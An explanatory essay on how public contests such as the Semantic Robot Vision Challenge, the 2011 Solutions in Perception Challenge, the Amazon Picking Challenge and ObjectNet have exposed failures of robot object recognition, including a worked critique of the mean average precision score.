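# Public contests as stress tests of robot vision

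## How a vision contest works and how robot vision fails

Robot perception is the step in which software turns camera images and other sensor data into an estimate of what is around the robot and where. For about two decades researchers have tested it partly through public contests, in which many teams run their software on the same scenes and the organisers rank them by one score. When many independently built systems go wrong on the same scene, the fault is probably not in one team's code, so contest results also show where the methods of the time fail.

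In China Daily's *Aussie scientists set up contest to foil cocky robots*, Niko Sünderhauf, an organiser of the 2019 Robotic Vision Challenge, described a failure that worried him. A vision system trained on 100 kinds of object will confidently mistake something of another kind for one of the hundred, he said, and the robot will then act on the mistake. The article gives the examples of a robot putting a laptop in the dishwasher or a cat in the bathtub.

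Robot vision fails partly because a test can include kinds of objects that were absent from training, which researchers call open-set conditions. Sünderhauf, Brock and colleagues (2018) argue in *The Limits and Potentials of Deep Learning for Robotics* that a working robot will inevitably meet such objects, while developers commonly assume one fixed list of classes for both training and use. The usual classifiers have no good way to decline to label an unfamiliar object. Many end in a softmax layer, which converts the network's raw scores into shares that add up to one across the known classes. A classifier with a hundred classes therefore divides all its confidence among those hundred, whatever the picture shows. A linear classifier draws a flat boundary between, say, cups and everything else. The cup side extends without limit, so an object that resembles no cup in the training data can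 still fall deep inside it.

A detector can also fail by reporting unreliable confidence. It is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so about 80 in 100 of the objects it labels "cup" at 80% should be cups. Sünderhauf and colleagues report that softmax scores do not meet this standard. This matters because a robot can combine the detector's output with other evidence, such as a depth sensor or the previous second of video, and the rules for combining evidence need real probabilities. Even a detector that is well calibrated on its hundred classes can be badly wrong about an object from outside them.

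### Four ways to get an object wrong

Object detection means reporting which objects are in an image and where, usually as labelled boxes. In *What can robotics research learn from computer vision research?*, Corke, Dayoub and colleagues (2020) distinguish four ways it can go wrong. The detector can miss an object, give it the wrong label, locate it badly, or report an object that does not exist. On a kitchen table, it might miss a glass, label a phone as a remote control, box only the handle of a pan, or report a cup where there is only glare.

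Contest scores usually count only missed objects and false positives (reported objects that are not there), so all four types of error must be recorded as one or both of these. If a robot labels the phone as a remote control, a typical scoring program records a missed phone and a false positive for the remote control. A box too far off its target also counts as both a miss and a false positive. Sünderhauf's unknown object is not in the organisers' list of classes, so it cannot count as missed, and a confident label on it counts only as a false positive. Two entries with the same totals can therefore have quite different failure modes, which are recurring errors that someone can describe and provoke again.

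### Pictures from a robot's camera

Most detectors learn from web photographs that people took on purpose. Corke and colleagues point out that the subject is generally centred, unobstructed and well exposed. The best-known vision contest was designed for photographs rather than robots. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) gives the contest's goal as estimating the content of photographs for retrieval and automatic annotation, and the organisers gathered the pictures from Flickr and other search engines.

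For the 2019 contest described in *The Probabilistic Object Detection Challenge*, Skinner, Hall and colleagues (2019) simulated the view from a robot's camera, with day and night lighting and several camera heights. The simulated robot sometimes comes so close to a bed or table that the object no longer fits in the frame. It also gets stuck on corners with its camera facing a wall, and it moves uneven distances between frames. Physical robots are also limited by their sensors. According to *Trends, Challenges and Adopted Strategies in RoboCup@Home (2019 version)* (2019), a review of a yearly contest for home-service robots, the depth cameras in use as of 2018 often limited detection to about 4 metres, and direct sunlight, darkness and transparent objects were still open problems.

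The images also depend on one another. Consecutive frames show nearly the same scene, so a thousand frames of video provide far fewer than a thousand independent tests, and one badly placed lamp can spoil many frames in a row. The robot's movements also determine what comes into view. If it mistakes a shadow for an obstacle and turns left, every later image will be different. These dependencies can also help. When a detection is uncertain, the robot can combine evidence from several frames or move its camera to a better position, which a program sorting web photographs cannot do. Sünderhauf and colleagues judged in 2018 that detection research rarely used either possibility.

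### Three sources of difficulty

A test scene can be hard because of ordinary variation, such as a mug that is further away, turned around, half behind a kettle, or in evening light. It can also be hard because it is rare in daily life, such as a chair lying on its back, even though it wasn't designed to fool a particular system. Or it can contain an adversarial input, which someone searched for or made to cause an error.

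*On Physical Adversarial Patches for Object Detection* (2019) shows how much damage an adversarial input can do. The experimenters ran the detector YOLOv3 on a standard set of photographs, then added an image patch computed with the DPatch method. The detector's score fell from 55.4% to 9.2% on the usual scale for detection, which the end of this section explains. A household is unlikely to produce anything with that effect by accident. But Sünderhauf and colleagues hold that rotating an object, changing its size or partly hiding it is enough to make a recognition system fail. They recommend borrowing from psychophysics, the laboratory study of perception, and changing one property of the scene in small steps until recognition fails.

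The conclusions that a failure supports depend on which source the contest draws on. If a detector misses one mug in five under ordinary variation, and the variation in the test resembles that in real homes, a buyer can expect roughly the same rate. A failure on overturned chairs shows a gap in what the system has learned, but how much that gap matters in practice depends on how often chairs fall over. An adversarial failure proves that an error exists and that a determined person can find it, but it can't be used to estimate how often errors occur. The first two kinds of failure often involve distribution shift, a systematic difference between the training data and the data the system receives in use.

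### The parts of a contest

*AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (Sculley, Cukierski and colleagues, 2025) defines an AI competition as a problem that independent teams attempt in parallel within a limited time, with an objective function for ranking their solutions. A vision contest has a task, a hidden test set, a score, a leaderboard and a deadline. The task fixes what an entry must output, for example a labelled box for every object. Entrants never see the correct answers, called the ground truth, for the scenes in the hidden test set. The score measures how far an entry's output is from the ground truth, and the leaderboard publicly ranks entries by score. In the ImageNet contest, teams received labelled photographs for training and unlabelled ones for testing, sent their answers to an evaluation server, and learned the results when the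 contest period closed. Successful teams then explained their methods at a workshop.

Keeping the answers hidden is hard. Sculley and colleagues, writing as staff of the contest platform Kaggle, describe a competition to find artificial signals in radio-telescope data. The organisers had processed the files one class at a time, so entrants could work out the answers from the file timestamps. In an earthquake-prediction contest, a few teams found a research paper that described the test data. The deadline helps because all teams face a new test and none has years to adapt to it.

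Sculley and colleagues were surprised to find that contest rankings mostly stay the same on fresh data, even though teams tune their entries to a leaderboard. They cite work in which other researchers collected new test images for ImageNet models and found the order of the models remarkably stable, and a similar result for Kaggle's public and private rankings. Kaggle has an interest in that conclusion, but the ImageNet result does not depend on Kaggle's contests.

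### The case for evaluation over demonstration

Corke and colleagues, several of whom also ran the 2019 challenge, begin with an impression many roboticists share, that computer vision has advanced quickly while robotics has moved slowly. They attribute part of the difference to deep learning and much of it to method. A vision researcher can report that one algorithm beats another by a stated percentage on a stated measure, whereas they say a roboticist typically shows a video and reports that "my robot worked", without giving the number of attempts or the conditions. Roboticists call this an experiment in their papers but rarely state the hypothesis they are testing.

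Public vision contests follow the model of ImageNet, which began in 2010 with 1,000 categories and more than a million training photographs. Entrants could offer five labels per photograph, and an answer counted as wrong only if none of the five was correct. Russakovsky and colleagues report that the winner's error by this measure was 28.2% in 2010 and 25.8% in 2011. In 2012 a team from Toronto entered a large convolutional network, now known as AlexNet, and reached 16.4%, while the runner-up had 26.2%. The winning error was 6.7% in 2014. By 2017, when the organisers retired the classification track, it had fallen to 2.25%, according to the textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026).

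Corke and colleagues infer from this history that standard datasets, a competition with many capable rivals, and immediate publication online lead to rapid progress. They argue that robotics has so many datasets that no single one dominates, and that a dataset changes little without a contest attached. Runs on a physical robot also cannot be repeated exactly, because noise in the first image slightly alters the first movement, which alters the second image, and the runs diverge from there. Corke and colleagues therefore conclude that only simulation allows repeatable evaluation. That is right for exact repetition, but a team can also evaluate a physical robot by running it fifty times and reporting the success rate, which goes beyond the "my robot worked" style of reporting.

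How much of the progress the contest caused is less clear than the recipe suggests. Corke and colleagues also mention large datasets, graphics processors, new learning algorithms and commercial money, all of which arrived in the same years, and there is no field of computer vision without contests for comparison. *Academic competitions* (2023) describes the ImageNet challenge as a catalyst and test bed for the new network designs, but not as what provoked them. The entries fit that view, and contests of this kind may do more to spread good ideas than to produce them. AlexNet's ten-point lead was hard to dismiss because the winners had not chosen the test, and the vast majority of entries in 2013 used convolutional networks.

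Corke and colleagues also raise many doubts about copying the method for robots. The accuracy of leading networks drops by 10% to 14% when researchers test them on data from outside their benchmark, and by about 40% on ObjectNet, a test that shows objects from unusual viewpoints. The rankings can still be as stable as Sculley and colleagues describe, because all the entries can do worse without changing order. Allowing five guesses makes sense for an app that helps a person identify a leaf, since the person picks the right one, but a robot has to act alone. The ImageNet photographs are independent of one another and contain only listed classes, whereas a robot's actions affect what it sees next, and it can encounter objects from unlisted classes. When the 2019 challenge opened, Corke had already said in a statement from QUT (2019), the Queensland university that housed the organisers, that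 big vision contests had been very effective but had not pushed research on the problems an actual robot encounters.

Corke and colleagues worry that teams may fit their systems to a particular challenge, so organisers need to keep changing it. They also caution that a good result, especially in simulation, does not prove that a method works in all real settings. They estimate that robotics has orders of magnitude fewer possible entrants than computer vision, because it requires not only able students, open software and graphics processors but also robots, safe space and someone who can keep the machines running. Their approach depends on many smart competitors, so this shortage may be the most serious objection to it. In response, they built an online service that lets outsiders run code on real robots.

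### Mean average precision

Their remaining doubt is about the usual score for object detection, mean average precision (mAP). *Probabilistic Object Detection* (Hall, Dayoub and colleagues, 2018) describes how it is calculated for one class at a time, such as cups. The scoring program sorts all reported cups by confidence and goes down the list. It counts a reported box as correct if it can match it to the box around a real cup that no earlier report has been matched to. To match, the area the two boxes share, divided by the total area they cover, must exceed a threshold. After each reported box, the program records precision (the share of boxes so far that are correct) and recall (the share of real cups found so far).

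It then reads off precision at 101 evenly spaced levels of recall, from 0 to 1. At each level *r* it takes the best precision *p* reached at that recall or any higher one, and enters zero if the detector never got that far:

$$AP = \frac{1}{101}\sum_{r \in \{0,\,0.01,\,\dots,\,1\}} \; \max_{r' \ge r} \, p(r')$$

The mean of these values over all classes, and over overlap thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95, is the mAP.

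Suppose a picture contains two cups. A detector draws an exact box around each, with confidence 0.9 and 0.8, but also reports fifty cups that do not exist, each with confidence 0.3.

| Box | Confidence | Correct? | Precision so far | Recall so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | yes | 1/1 | 1/2 |
| 2 | 0.8 | yes | 2/2 | 2/2 |
| 3 | 0.3 | no | 2/3 | 2/2 |
| 4 | 0.3 | no | 2/4 | 2/2 |
| … | 0.3 | no | … | 2/2 |
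| 52 | 0.3 | no | 2/52 | 2/2 |

Recall is complete after the second box, at a precision of 1. Later boxes lower precision only at a recall level where the scoring program has already found a higher value, so the score is 100% with or without the fifty phantom cups. The score can stay perfect even when the phantoms have high confidence. In a test by Hall and colleagues, the phantoms had a confidence of 90% and the one correct box had 100%, and mAP was still perfect.

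Extra boxes can also raise the score. If the picture contains a third cup that the detector misses, the score drops to about 66%, because the program enters zeros for the top third of the recall levels. If the detector then adds twenty low-confidence guesses and only the last hits the third cup, precision at that point is only 3/22. That is still higher than zero, so the score rises to about 71% despite nineteen false positives.

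Hall and colleagues scored one detector twice on 5,000 photographs, first discarding every box with a confidence below 0.5, then only those below 0.05. With the lower limit, false positives rose from 20,444 to 130,009 and missed objects fell from 12,258 to 6,859, while mAP rose from 37.4% to 39.0%. The YOLOv3 score of 55.4% in *On Physical Adversarial Patches for Object Detection* also includes boxes with a confidence as low as 0.001. With a limit of 0.5, the default for real-time use, the same detector scores 40.9%.

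Mean average precision (mAP) falls when false positives rank above correct boxes, and a detector that ranks its guesses well is useful to anyone who can choose a confidence cut-off afterwards. But a robot in a kitchen needs its cut-off set in advance, and a team competing on mAP has little reason to look for a sensible one.

mAP also doesn't measure calibration. Redmon and Farhadi (2018), in *YOLOv3*, complain that only the rank order within each class matters. A team could therefore halve every confidence value in its entry without changing its mAP. Sünderhauf's robot could label the unfamiliar object with 99% or 55% confidence and get the same score, as long as the order of the boxes stayed the same. The 2019 challenge therefore used probability-based detection quality (PDQ), which also grades the uncertainty that a detector reports.

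## Early robot contests with household goods, 2007 to 2017

Well before the 2019 challenge, contests had robots look for ordinary household goods. They gave points for finding, locating or picking up objects, and did not use mAP or grade stated confidence. A robot could lose points for many reasons besides bad vision, such as a flat battery or a weak gripper. The results are therefore evidence about robot perception only where someone can separate vision failures from other failures.

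### A scavenger hunt with pictures from the web

The Semantic Robot Vision Challenge, which ran in 2007, 2008 and 2009, gave each robot a written list of objects to find in a room it had never visited. The robot had to collect its own pictures of the objects from the web without human help. Four robot teams and two software-only teams entered the first edition, at an AI conference in Vancouver. In *Curious George*, Helmer, Meger and colleagues (2007) describe the robot with which their team from the University of British Columbia (UBC) won. It had 30 minutes to download images and learn from them, 15 minutes to explore the room and take photographs, and 30 minutes to match its photographs to the list.

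For each object, the robot returned one photograph with one box drawn on it. The organisers compared this box with one drawn by a person. An overlap above 75% earned three points, above 50% two points, and above 25% one point. With only one box per object, the robot could not improve its score by adding more, as a detector can under mean average precision (mAP).

Curious George searched Google Images for the words on the list and gave priority to well-lit pictures with plain backgrounds, like those that shops use. Its software treated a background as plain if one uniform region filled at least 20% of the picture and 40% of the picture's border. It skipped sites such as Flickr, where the team had found many pictures blurry, mislabelled or cluttered. From the remaining images it extracted SIFT features, which are numerical descriptions of small patches that stay much the same when the patch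 moves, turns or changes size. The team had first tried to train a classifier on these features, but the web search produced few usable examples, and things with the same name looked very different. They instead compared the robot's photographs directly with individual web images. The software accepted a match when a single combination of shift, rotation and change of scale aligned many patches in the two images.

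The robot used a wide-angle stereo camera to look for anything that stood out from the floor or had a striking appearance, then pointed a second camera at the spot and zoomed in to photograph it. It photographed and correctly labelled seven of the 15 objects on the list. Helmer and colleagues show several successes, all from sharp close-ups. They also show the robot's best guesses at objects it never saw well, and those guesses are plainly wrong.

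Helmer, Meger and colleagues (2009) explain in *Semantic Robot Vision Challenge* why the task was so hard. Web pictures mostly show an object from one standard viewpoint, which a robot driving round a room often does not get, so the rules built in a distribution shift between the web pictures and the robot's photographs. Most of the robot's photographs also contained no listed object, so even a small rate of false positives per photograph would have produced more wrong answers than right ones. For the 2008 contest, the team put a strict matching stage first, which made few false positives but missed many objects when the list named only a general category. A looser category classifier then looked for the objects the strict stage had not found.

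Helmer and colleagues criticized the contest as a measurement. With one mug in the room, a team either found it or did not, so the difference between two teams could easily be luck. The arena was small and the objects stood on white tablecloths, which made it easy to separate an object from its background. A method that relied on this could do well in the contest and fail in a home. Helmer and colleagues also found that although the rules encouraged teams to share code, nobody seemed to reuse it, because each program was written for one robot's cameras and computers.

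They proposed many changes to the rules:

- Organisers could publish a longer list of possible object classes in advance, so that teams could train on properly labelled pictures from many viewpoints.
- The arena could have a kitchen and a bedroom with objects in their usual places, which would let a robot use the room as a clue.
- The software-only league could use a large set of images from real homes and offices, together with the camera's position for each image. This would provide enough objects for a meaningful comparison.
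- Robots could earn points for identifying objects that were not on the list.
- Teams could receive a standard robot, or at least exact measurements of the furniture, so that they spent less effort on navigation.

Helmer and colleagues expected the furnished rooms to help a robot that uses context, for example by letting it reject a match in a place where the object does not belong. That is reasonable for typical homes, but a contest in such rooms would also reward a system for assuming that objects are where they should be. Such a system may do worse when an object is out of place, such as a shoe in the fridge.

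Google's *The 2009 Semantic Robot Vision Challenge* (2010) lists the contest's 20 objects, which ranged from a pumpkin to a particular Enya CD. It reports that teams knew five general classes beforehand (laptop, dinosaur, bottle, toy car and frying pan). Five teams entered, three of them with robots, and only one robot found any of the objects.

The three robots had different problems. The US Naval Academy's machine, by far the cheapest, labelled a few objects correctly, but the weight of its laptop soon drained its batteries. Kansas State University's robot drove through most of the arena but did not point its camera at enough objects. UBC's robot had the most elaborate search method. It mapped the room, found flat surfaces such as tabletops, measured what stuck up from them and went back to photograph each candidate. It performed well in several unscored runs, but in the scored run the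 program running its main camera crashed, and the robot identified nothing.

The organisers reported very high scores in the software-only league, where teams received photographs of the arena. Teams whose robots had failed were among the high scorers, so UBC's score of zero is not evidence that its recognition software was bad. The 2009 robot scores mostly reflect how hard it was to keep cameras, laptops and motors working together for one run.

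### Recognition without the robot

The Solutions in Perception Challenge of 2011 tested perception without driving or grasping. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and Willow Garage, a Californian robotics company, organised it to learn which perception problems researchers had already solved. At the launch, Tsai Hong of NIST said that hundreds or even thousands of algorithms already existed for identifying objects and working out their position, but that there was no way to compare them.

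Teams submitted code, and the organisers ran all of it on the same recordings from a Kinect, an inexpensive sensor that records distance as well as colour. Each program first learned the objects from recordings that showed them from all sides. It then had to name the objects in new recordings and estimate their pose (position and orientation). Marvel, Hong and Messina report in *2011 Solutions in Perception Challenge Performance Metrics and Results* that more than 30 groups responded to the first call. Twelve registered, and seven delivered code that compiled and ran.

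The test included 35 household objects and a set of machined metal parts made by NIST. According to *NIST contests in China put next-gen robot technologies to the test* (2011), the University of California, Berkeley won with 68.78%, followed by Jacobs University in Bremen with 66.41% and Stanford with 53.61%. Willow Garage had also run its own software for comparison, outside the competition. A forum user, Julius (2011), gives its score as 50.86% in *Scores of tod_detecting / tod_training in "Solutions in Perceptions Challenge 2011"*.

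For the metal parts, Marvel and colleagues published enough detail to show how the entries failed. NIST used 399 recorded frames, each with one or three parts, for a total of 831 parts to find. A precisely machined turntable held them, so the organisers knew every true pose. A position error below 1 cm earned full marks and one above 3 cm earned nothing, with a sliding scale in between. For orientation the limits were 2 and 20 degrees. Half the score for a frame came from recognition and half from pose:

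$$\text{frame score} = \max\left(\frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{h - \frac{1}{2}(m+f)}{M} + \frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{s_T + s_R}{2},\; 0\right)$$

Here *M* is the number of parts in the frame, *h* the number found, *m* the number missed and *f* the number of false positives, while *s_T* and *s_R* are the average marks for position and orientation. A program that finds two parts out of four and reports no false positives scores (2 − 1)/4, or 25%, for recognition. Marvel and colleagues made the scoring this strict partly to stop teams from reporting every part in every frame.

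| Entry | Parts found (of 831) | False positives | Position | Orientation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team 3 | 750 | 2 | 83.12% | 72.05% | 82.14% |
| Team 6 | 734 | 50 | 81.09% | 76.39% | 78.30% |
| Team 7 | 812 | 23 | 42.58% | 74.44% | 76.28% |
| Willow Garage baseline | 775 | 77 | 84.48% | 55.49% | 75.79% |
| Team 4 | 686 | 36 | 52.44% | 35.49% | 58.47% |
| Team 5 | 156 | 727 | 0.00% | 0.33% | 3.19% |
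| Team 1 | 719 | 3,556 | 0.76% | 28.00% | 0.16% |
| Team 2 | 60 | 759 | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.03% |

Team 1 found more parts than Team 4 but also reported about nine parts per frame that weren't there, and its total score was close to zero. Unlike mAP, the NIST score penalises false detections even when their confidence is low, so each team had to choose a sensible confidence cut-off.

Marvel and colleagues conclude that the leading teams differed mainly in how well they identified which parts were present. Their figures support this for the gap between the top and bottom of the ranking, but less well for the differences among the top three. Team 7 found the most parts by a wide margin, with few false positives, but came third because it estimated their positions poorly. It would have won with Team 3's position score. A robot arm needs to both identify and locate parts, since a gripper that closes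 3 cm away from a bolt will miss it.

The metal parts were probably the easier portion of the test. Tang, Miller and colleagues, who won the contest for Berkeley, note in *A Textured Object Recognition Pipeline for Color and Depth Image Data* that NIST's parts carried distinctive artificial colours and patterns. Their software found the tabletop in the depth data, separated the objects on it into clusters, and compared each cluster's SIFT features and colours with stored 3D models. On the household objects used in the contest, their winning entry had a precision of 95.30% and a recall of 84.10%, which means it missed about 69 of the 434 objects in those scenes.

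SIFT features depend on visible detail, so a printed cereal box has hundreds of them and a plain white mug has very few. Tang and colleagues report that the organisers hand-picked only objects with plenty of texture for the contest. The organisers had also released a considerably harder practice set. Many of its scenes contained six objects that partly hid one another, some objects had little texture, and some had never appeared in the training data. Tang and colleagues tested an improved version of their software on both sets. Recall was 90.23% on the contest scenes and 64.79% on the practice scenes, and precision fell from 98.73% to 88.75%.

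This comparison is more useful than the ranking for understanding failure, because the software was the same and only the scenes changed. The practice set combined hidden objects, plain surfaces and unfamiliar items, so it is unclear how much each contributed to the drop. For a buyer, the practice figure is the better guide to performance in an ordinary kitchen, because ordinary kitchens contain items such as white mugs.

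The contest also showed the value of checking a guess against the measured shape of the scene. Marvel and colleagues trace the long lists of false positives partly to programs that let several objects occupy the same space. Vaskevicius, Pathak and colleagues (2012) explain in *The Jacobs Robotics Approach to Object Recognition and Localization* that the runner-up's software checked its guesses by projecting the 3D model of each suspected object back into the scene and testing whether the sensor would have recorded such a view. Tang and colleagues added a similar check after the contest, along with better handling of objects that touch.

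### Amazon's shelf of 25 products

Physical robots returned to the contests in 2015, when Amazon held its first Picking Challenge at a robotics conference in Seattle. Robots had to do a simplified version of a warehouse worker's job. Correll, Bekris and colleagues (2016), who include both organisers and competitors, describe the rules and results in *Analysis and Observations from the First Amazon Picking Challenge*.

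A robot had 20 minutes to move twelve products from the twelve bins of a shelf into a container without human help. Teams knew all 25 possible products in advance. Before each run they received a file listing the products in each bin, as a warehouse's stock system would. The robot therefore only had to identify the target product among the few listed for its bin, and never had to recognize an unknown object.

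The organisers controlled difficulty mainly through clutter. A correct pick earned 10 points from a bin with no other items, 15 from a bin with one other item and 20 from a fuller bin, with one to three bonus points for awkward products. A robot lost 12 points for removing a wrong item, 5 for damaging an item and 3 for dropping its target. The maximum score was 190.

Some of the products were hard for the robots to see. Most sensors failed on a pencil cup made of black wire mesh, and shiny packaging interfered with the depth cameras. Other products were easy to see but hard to handle, such as a cracker box that had to be tilted to come out of its bin, or paperbacks that could fall open in mid-air.

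The winners, Team RBO from the Technical University of Berlin, scored 148 points with ten correct picks and one wrong one. MIT came second with 88 points and seven picks, and Team Grizzly, from Oakland University and the company Dataspeed, came third with 35 points and three picks. About half of the 26 teams scored nothing. Together, the teams made 36 correct picks, 17 of them by the top two, along with seven wrong picks and four drops. If every team had attempted its full list, there would have been 312 targets, so the teams collected about one in nine.

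It is unclear from these totals how often vision was to blame. A wrong pick usually points to a recognition error, but there were only seven. Far more often a robot delivered nothing, which could mean it had not seen the item, misjudged its position, failed to grip it or stopped working. Correll and colleagues had little data on individual grasps because the robots broke down in so many ways. Results for single products don't separate vision from grasping either. Robots picked the glue bottle seven times and the spark plug, a target in every layout, only once. But the bottle stood upright, usually alone and away from the walls, while the spark plug came in a small box that was harder both to detect and to grasp.

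The most direct evidence about vision came from unplanned differences between copies of the same product. Amazon's organisers had chosen and ordered the products beforehand, but some rubber ducks came in a plastic bag and others did not, which Correll and colleagues say had a dramatic effect on perception. Some stacks of plastic cups had a blue cup on the outside and others a red one, and the crayon boxes came in two designs. The organisers let each team choose the version it preferred. This was fair to the competitors, but it removed a distribution shift that every real warehouse has, so the scores are probably higher than they would have been on unselected stock.

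### What the teams blamed

A few weeks later the organisers surveyed the teams, asking them to rank six aspects of the contest by difficulty, and 25 of the 26 answered. On a scale where 6 is hardest, perception averaged 4.52, grasping 4.36, planning and control 3.75, and mechanical design 3.36. Team coordination and robot dynamics averaged about 2.5 each. Asked which skills they had lacked, the teams named computer vision nine times, more than twice as often as any other skill.

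Perception's lead over grasping is small for 25 answers, and teams may not always have known why an attempt failed. If the software estimates a box's position 2 cm too far to the left, the gripper misses, and an observer sees what looks like a bad grasp. Most teams seem to have recognised the connection, since 21 of the 25 agreed that perception needed to be better integrated with motion planning.

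Correll and colleagues report that the top three teams all said they had too little background in vision, while groups known for vision research did less well. They suggest that free software libraries may have given every team the basics, and that the shelf may have posed a different problem from the ones vision researchers had been studying. Team RBO wrote its own recognition software for the contest, combining simple cues such as colour, edges and height above the shelf floor.

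Good hardware could also make up for weak vision. RBO picked up items with a suction cup on a vacuum cleaner hose. Suction needs only one patch of surface, while a two-fingered gripper must line up with opposite sides of an object, so a robot using suction can tolerate a larger error in its estimate of the object's pose. Eight of the 13 teams that scored above zero used some form of suction. The robot from Japan's Team K lifted an item before identifying it in the gripper, then put it back if it was the wrong one. This did not work reliably. The team made four correct picks and three wrong ones, and finished with 15 points.

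Tobe (2015), in *Amazon challenges robotics' hot topic*, reports that several companies with their own picking software stayed out of Amazon's 2015 contest because the rules required entrants to publish their code. Its low scores therefore mainly reflect what university groups could build in a few months.

### Objects revealed late

Amazon repeated the contest in Leipzig in 2016 and in Nagoya in 2017, with fuller containers and a second task, putting items away. A team from Delft won both tasks in 2016. Up to that year, teams could spend months photographing every product and tuning their software to it. In 2017, about half the items in each run were new, and Amazon gave them to teams less than an hour before the start.

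The overall winner in 2017 was the Australian Centre for Robotic Vision, whose researchers later organised the 2019 challenge. Its team took a handful of photographs of each new item and briefly retrained a network that assigns every pixel of an image to an object. A joint team from MIT and Princeton, which won the task of putting items away, did no retraining. Its robot grasped whatever it could before identifying it and lifted it clear of the clutter. A network then compared the view of the item with product photographs and chose the closest match. Team K had also grasped items before identifying them in 2015, but its recognition was much worse.

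The Amazon contest revealed new objects late and gave teams half an hour to learn about them, the same time robots had in the 2007 scavenger hunt. The Amazon teams had an easier task because they could show the actual items to their own cameras instead of relying on shop pictures from the web. In both contests, the short notice kept teams from spending months tuning their systems to particular objects and tested how quickly a system could learn.

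However, it does not create open-set conditions, because every item in the container was already on the software's list when the run began. Choosing the closest match was therefore a sound strategy. In a home, where an object may match nothing on the list, the same strategy would produce the confident mistakes that worried Sünderhauf. To test for such mistakes, organisers have to include objects that the system never gets a chance to learn, as Willow Garage's practice set did.

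The DARPA Robotics Challenge was a contest for disaster-response robots run by the US military's research agency. At the 2015 finals in California, the tasks included driving a vehicle, opening a door, turning a valve and cutting a hole in a wall, as well as a surprise task that was kept secret beforehand. The surprise task was to pull a lever on the first day and to move a plug from one socket to another on the second.

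A surprise task is a stricter test of flexibility than a new product on a shelf, because the team must work out new movements as well as recognise a new object. But the robots at the DARPA finals had human operators, who could not see the course and relied on the robot's camera images and depth data. An operator could recognise the plug on a screen, mark its position and tell the robot where to put its hand. DARPA restricted the radio link during parts of the course, which pushed teams to let the robot do more by itself, but it did not require the software to recognise anything unaided. Completing the plug task therefore shows that a person and a robot together could deal with something unexpected, and a failure could equally be due to the operator, the radio link, the robot's balance or its hand.

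## Household objects in unusual positions, and images made by attackers

The robot contests up to 2017 used a few dozen objects at a time, too few to show how much recognition depends on how an object is lying or the room it is in. In 2019 researchers at MIT and IBM presented a far larger test of this, which needed no robot. They paid people to photograph 313 kinds of household object at home, in positions and rooms that software chose at random (Barbu, Mayo and colleagues, 2019, *ObjectNet*). Boris Katz, one of the team, says in Axios' *An obstacle course to make AI better* that a robot should recognise a chair lying upside down on the floor and not mistake it for a backpack.

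In 2017 and 2018, researchers at Google Brain, one of Google's AI research groups, set up contests in which entrants made images to defeat a particular system. Nobody arranged the household scenes for that purpose.

### Photographs made to order

Barbu and colleagues started from a list of 420 common household objects. They dropped 55, for example because people could not easily move them (beds) or might get hurt (fire alarms), and another 52 because they were too rare. The photographers were workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. Each worker saw ten kinds of object and picked one they had on hand, or asked for another ten. The software offered rarer kinds more often, which kept the classes roughly equal in size. The software described each object in one to four words and, except for forks and spoons, showed no picture, because a picture might have led workers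 to look for an object that resembled it.

The software then randomly chose one of four rooms (kitchen, living room, bedroom or washroom), one of three camera angles (from above, at 45 degrees or from the side) and one of 50 rotations. Because a rotation is hard to describe in words, the worker's phone displayed a box with named faces, such as the front and top of a chair, and rotated it to the required position. The box stayed over the camera picture while the worker aligned the object with it. Workers were accurate to within about 20 degrees.

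Barbu and colleagues kept 50,000 of the 95,824 photographs that 5,982 workers sent in. In 23% of the photographs, the worker did not have the requested object and had photographed a screen instead. Another large group came from offices that employ many Mechanical Turk workers, where the same backgrounds would have recurred. The team told its checkers to be permissive so that they would not reject a picture just because the object was hard to recognise.

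Barbu and colleagues published ObjectNet without a training set. Anyone may download the photographs, so ObjectNet, unlike a hidden test set, relies on researchers to respect its licence, which forbids using the images to adjust the parameters of any model. Each picture also has a red border one pixel wide, which makes copies easier to find in training data. Testers remove the border just before the test.

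### The fall in accuracy

Barbu and colleagues tested six networks trained on ImageNet, dating from 2012 (AlexNet) to 2018, on ObjectNet photographs of the 113 kinds of object that the two datasets share. Accuracy was 40 to 45 percentage points lower than on ImageNet's own photographs of the same classes, whether a network had one guess or five. With a single guess, one of the networks, ResNet-152, named 29% of the objects correctly. It recognized 60% to 80% of safety pins, drills and plungers, but fewer than 5% of French presses, pitchers and plates. In a small preliminary test, seven people were about 95% accurate when asked which objects were in the scene.

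The photographs are otherwise easy: the object is usually near the centre, little or nothing hides it, and many backgrounds are fairly tidy. Barbu and colleagues therefore attribute the fall to the three properties they controlled. They report gaps between the best and worst cases of 15 points for room, 20 for rotation, and 15 for camera angle.

Those three figures are less reliable than the overall fall. The team ranked the rooms from best to worst separately for each class and then averaged the results. Some room will rank first in each class even if the room has no effect on accuracy. A class has about 164 photographs, or 41 per room. At an accuracy near 29%, chance alone would produce a gap of more than ten points between the best and worst of four rooms. The gap for rooms may therefore be mostly noise.

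Barbu and colleagues' retraining experiment is better evidence that the variety of the photographs matters. They made one exception to their ban on training with the pictures and retrained the last layer of ResNet-152 on some of them. Eight pictures per class raised its accuracy from 29% to 39%, and 64 per class raised it to 50%. On eleven other datasets, earlier researchers had gained about 37 percentage points from eight pictures per class. Those datasets apparently have regularities, such as a usual background, that a network picks up from a few examples, and photographing objects in random rooms and rotations removes many of these regularities. The comparison would be stronger if the team had retrained the whole network.

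### Cropping to the object

In *ObjectNet Dataset* (2020), Ali Borji objected that the test mixed two tasks. He argued that ImageNet photographs mostly show one object close up, while ObjectNet photographs often show several. A network that answers "bed" when the labelled object is a pillow may have correctly named another object in the picture. Borji drew a box around the labelled object in all 18,574 photographs of the classes shared by the two datasets and gave six networks only the contents of the box.

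In the later version of this work, *Contemplating real-world object classification* (2021), Borji reports that cropping raised accuracy 10 to 15 points above the figures Barbu and colleagues had published. The gain was 20 to 30 points when he ran his own code on both the whole photographs and the crops. His scores for whole photographs were lower than theirs, possibly because he did not average a network's answers over several altered copies of each picture. The effect was clearest for bananas, where accuracy rose from about 27% on whole photographs to 70% on crops.

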